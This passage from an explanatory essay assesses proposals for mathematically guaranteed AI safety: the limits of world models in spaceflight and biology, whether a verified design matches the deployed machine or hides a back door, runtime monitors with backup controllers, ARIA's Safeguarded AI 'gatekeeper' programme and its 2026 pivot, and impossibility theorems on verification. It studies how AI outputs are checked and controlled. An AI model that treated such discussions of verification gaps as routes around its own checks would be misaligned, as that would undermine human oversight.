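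### Can anyone model enough of the world?

Dickson thinks the world model is the biggest obstacle. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on software for the Perseverance rover, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so even perfect software would leave about 80 percent of that risk.

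Biology is harder still. Dickson considers a machine that makes DNA to order and comes with a proof that its products are harmless. He argues that predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating the whole body. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and in 2022 one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell.

Dickson's objection partly misreads the proposal. One of the proposal's examples is a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which is a much narrower claim. If those pathogens are on a list, the machine can check each order against it, much like matching patterns in an access policy. The objection still applies to new viruses, because they would not be on the list.

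Ammann replies that a world model can be sound without being exact. To show that a virus can't infect people, she writes, it is enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. The check can err on the safe side, and it would also block some useful gene therapies. But it still requires a trustworthy model of how any two proteins interact, and it covers only one route to harm. Dickson had mentioned another, inserting DNA directly into human cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds likens such demands to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

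Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so if such systems are possible, good world models are too. This is plausible, but a verifier needs a world model that people can inspect, and a neural network may predict well without providing one. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this problem for human behaviour, where they expect a trade-off between accuracy and clarity. They propose allowing for a whole range of things people might do. That range may be so wide that the verifier rejects almost every plan, as with self-driving cars in rush-hour traffic.

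AI systems can help with some of this work, and they have already made proofs about cryptographic code much easier to produce. But Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, and his doubts were about models, specifications and measurements of the real world.

### Is this the machine in the proof?

Suppose somebody proves that a design for a DNA machine is safe. Dickson asks how a buyer can know that the machine on the bench matches the design, down to its wiring, and has no secret back door. The problem is worse for a chatbot on the internet, because the user sees only text and can't tell which system produced it. He concludes that such proofs would need continuous physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

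Ammann proposes tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic signatures that tie a proof to a particular system. A signature can show that a program is the one the verifier examined, but not that a thermometer is accurate. She agrees that users would still have to trust the hardware.

She also recommends a monitor that compares the running system with the world model. If the tank warms by 2.5 degrees in the first minute, the model is wrong, and a simpler backup controller can turn the heater off. In a comment under her post, Hatfield-Dodds objected that such a monitor would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That is too harsh, since the guarantee depends on the model, which the monitor tests. But monitoring works only if the backup can still prevent the harm, which is easier for a tank than for a virus that has already left the laboratory.

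Hatfield-Dodds's main complaint is that advocates talk about narrow, well-understood systems when they discuss feasibility, but about the most powerful AI when they discuss importance. He called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration.

The strongest evidence that the critics are right about present methods comes from a document that supporters of the approach helped to write. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), published after a conference of more than 100 researchers and officials, states that formal verification and other techniques for quantifying risk cannot yet provide strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. It still recommends further research. Bengio, Russell and Max Tegmark, who all co-wrote the 2024 proposal, sat on the planning committee.

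### What became of Safeguarded AI

The largest attempt to build such a system was Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, the proposal's first author, directed the programme from its start in 2024. ARIA originally planned to show that powerful AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries while a "gatekeeper" checked its outputs mathematically. It hoped the results would persuade countries to allow powerful AI only with such a gatekeeper in place.

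The programme had planned to fund a team to train AI systems to use its mathematical tools. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) set an application deadline of 1 October 2025, with work to run until the end of 2027, but ARIA then cancelled the competition. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading AI system of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. He now thought that ordinary commercial systems would soon learn most of the necessary skills anyway, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants.

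Ammann, who has since taken over as director, published a revised plan in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme took the £18 million set aside for training and moved it to the mathematical tools. She also thinks a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

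ARIA also dropped a second planned call, for projects that would have controlled physical systems under quantitative guarantees. The plan had assumed that developers might not make the most dangerous AI openly available, in which case a gatekeeper could have offered a safer way to use it. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA dropped the call because it considers that assumption false. Earlier projects of this type, including one on supply chains for medicines, will finish as planned.

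ARIA cites the speed of AI progress and the state of politics, not a technical result, so none of this shows that the method failed. But the cancelled projects could have supplied the demonstration that Hatfield-Dodds asked for. The new targets are software, which engineers already knew how to specify.

### What impossibility theorems rule out

Some researchers argue that mathematics rules out a complete guarantee, however much progress is made. In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) measures the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that prints it. By this measure, a million random digits are much more complex than a million zeros. Hasan considers records of what an AI system did, each containing an input, an output and the policy that applies. Hasan's theorem states that, for any fixed proof system, once n is large enough,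 the system cannot prove any statement of the form "this record complies with the policy, and its complexity is greater than n".

Suppose that, for arbitrarily large n, one could prove that no program shorter than n can print a particular record. One could then write a program that searches through all proofs until it finds one for a given n, and prints the record that the proof is about. This program needs to contain only the search procedure and the number n, so for large n it is much shorter than n. Yet it prints the record, which contradicts the proof it found.

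Hasan concludes from this that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant records above a given complexity, but that doesn't follow. The theorem concerns proofs that a record is both compliant and complex, and the obstacle is proving that it is complex. For example, the shop's rule is that a refund must be more than $0 and at most $100. If the record of a $60 refund includes a million random characters from the customer, it may be impossible to prove how complex the record is, but anyone can prove that 60 is between 0 and 100. Hasan's own recommendation to attach a proof of compliance to each output depends on such proofs being possible.

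*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, by Panigrahy and Sharan, shows that under strict definitions a system can't be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume that it is accurate, and human-level if it always does at least as well as people. The conflict can arise from a sentence of the type made famous by the logician Kurt Gödel: "This system will never assert this sentence." Asserting the sentence would make it false, so an accurate system never asserts it, and the sentence is true. A person who trusts the system can work this out and assert the sentence, which the system can't do, so the system falls short of human level.

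This rules out a system that is never wrong and also matches people on every question. It allows a system that declines to answer a few contrived questions and is provably right about the rest. For neural networks with a fixed number of inputs, the main obstacle is the number of possible input values rather than logic. On a real computer that number is finite, so in principle a program could check them all. But a photograph with 150,528 colour values has about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁰ possible versions, so verifiers have to reason with bounds and cases, and they still run out of time.
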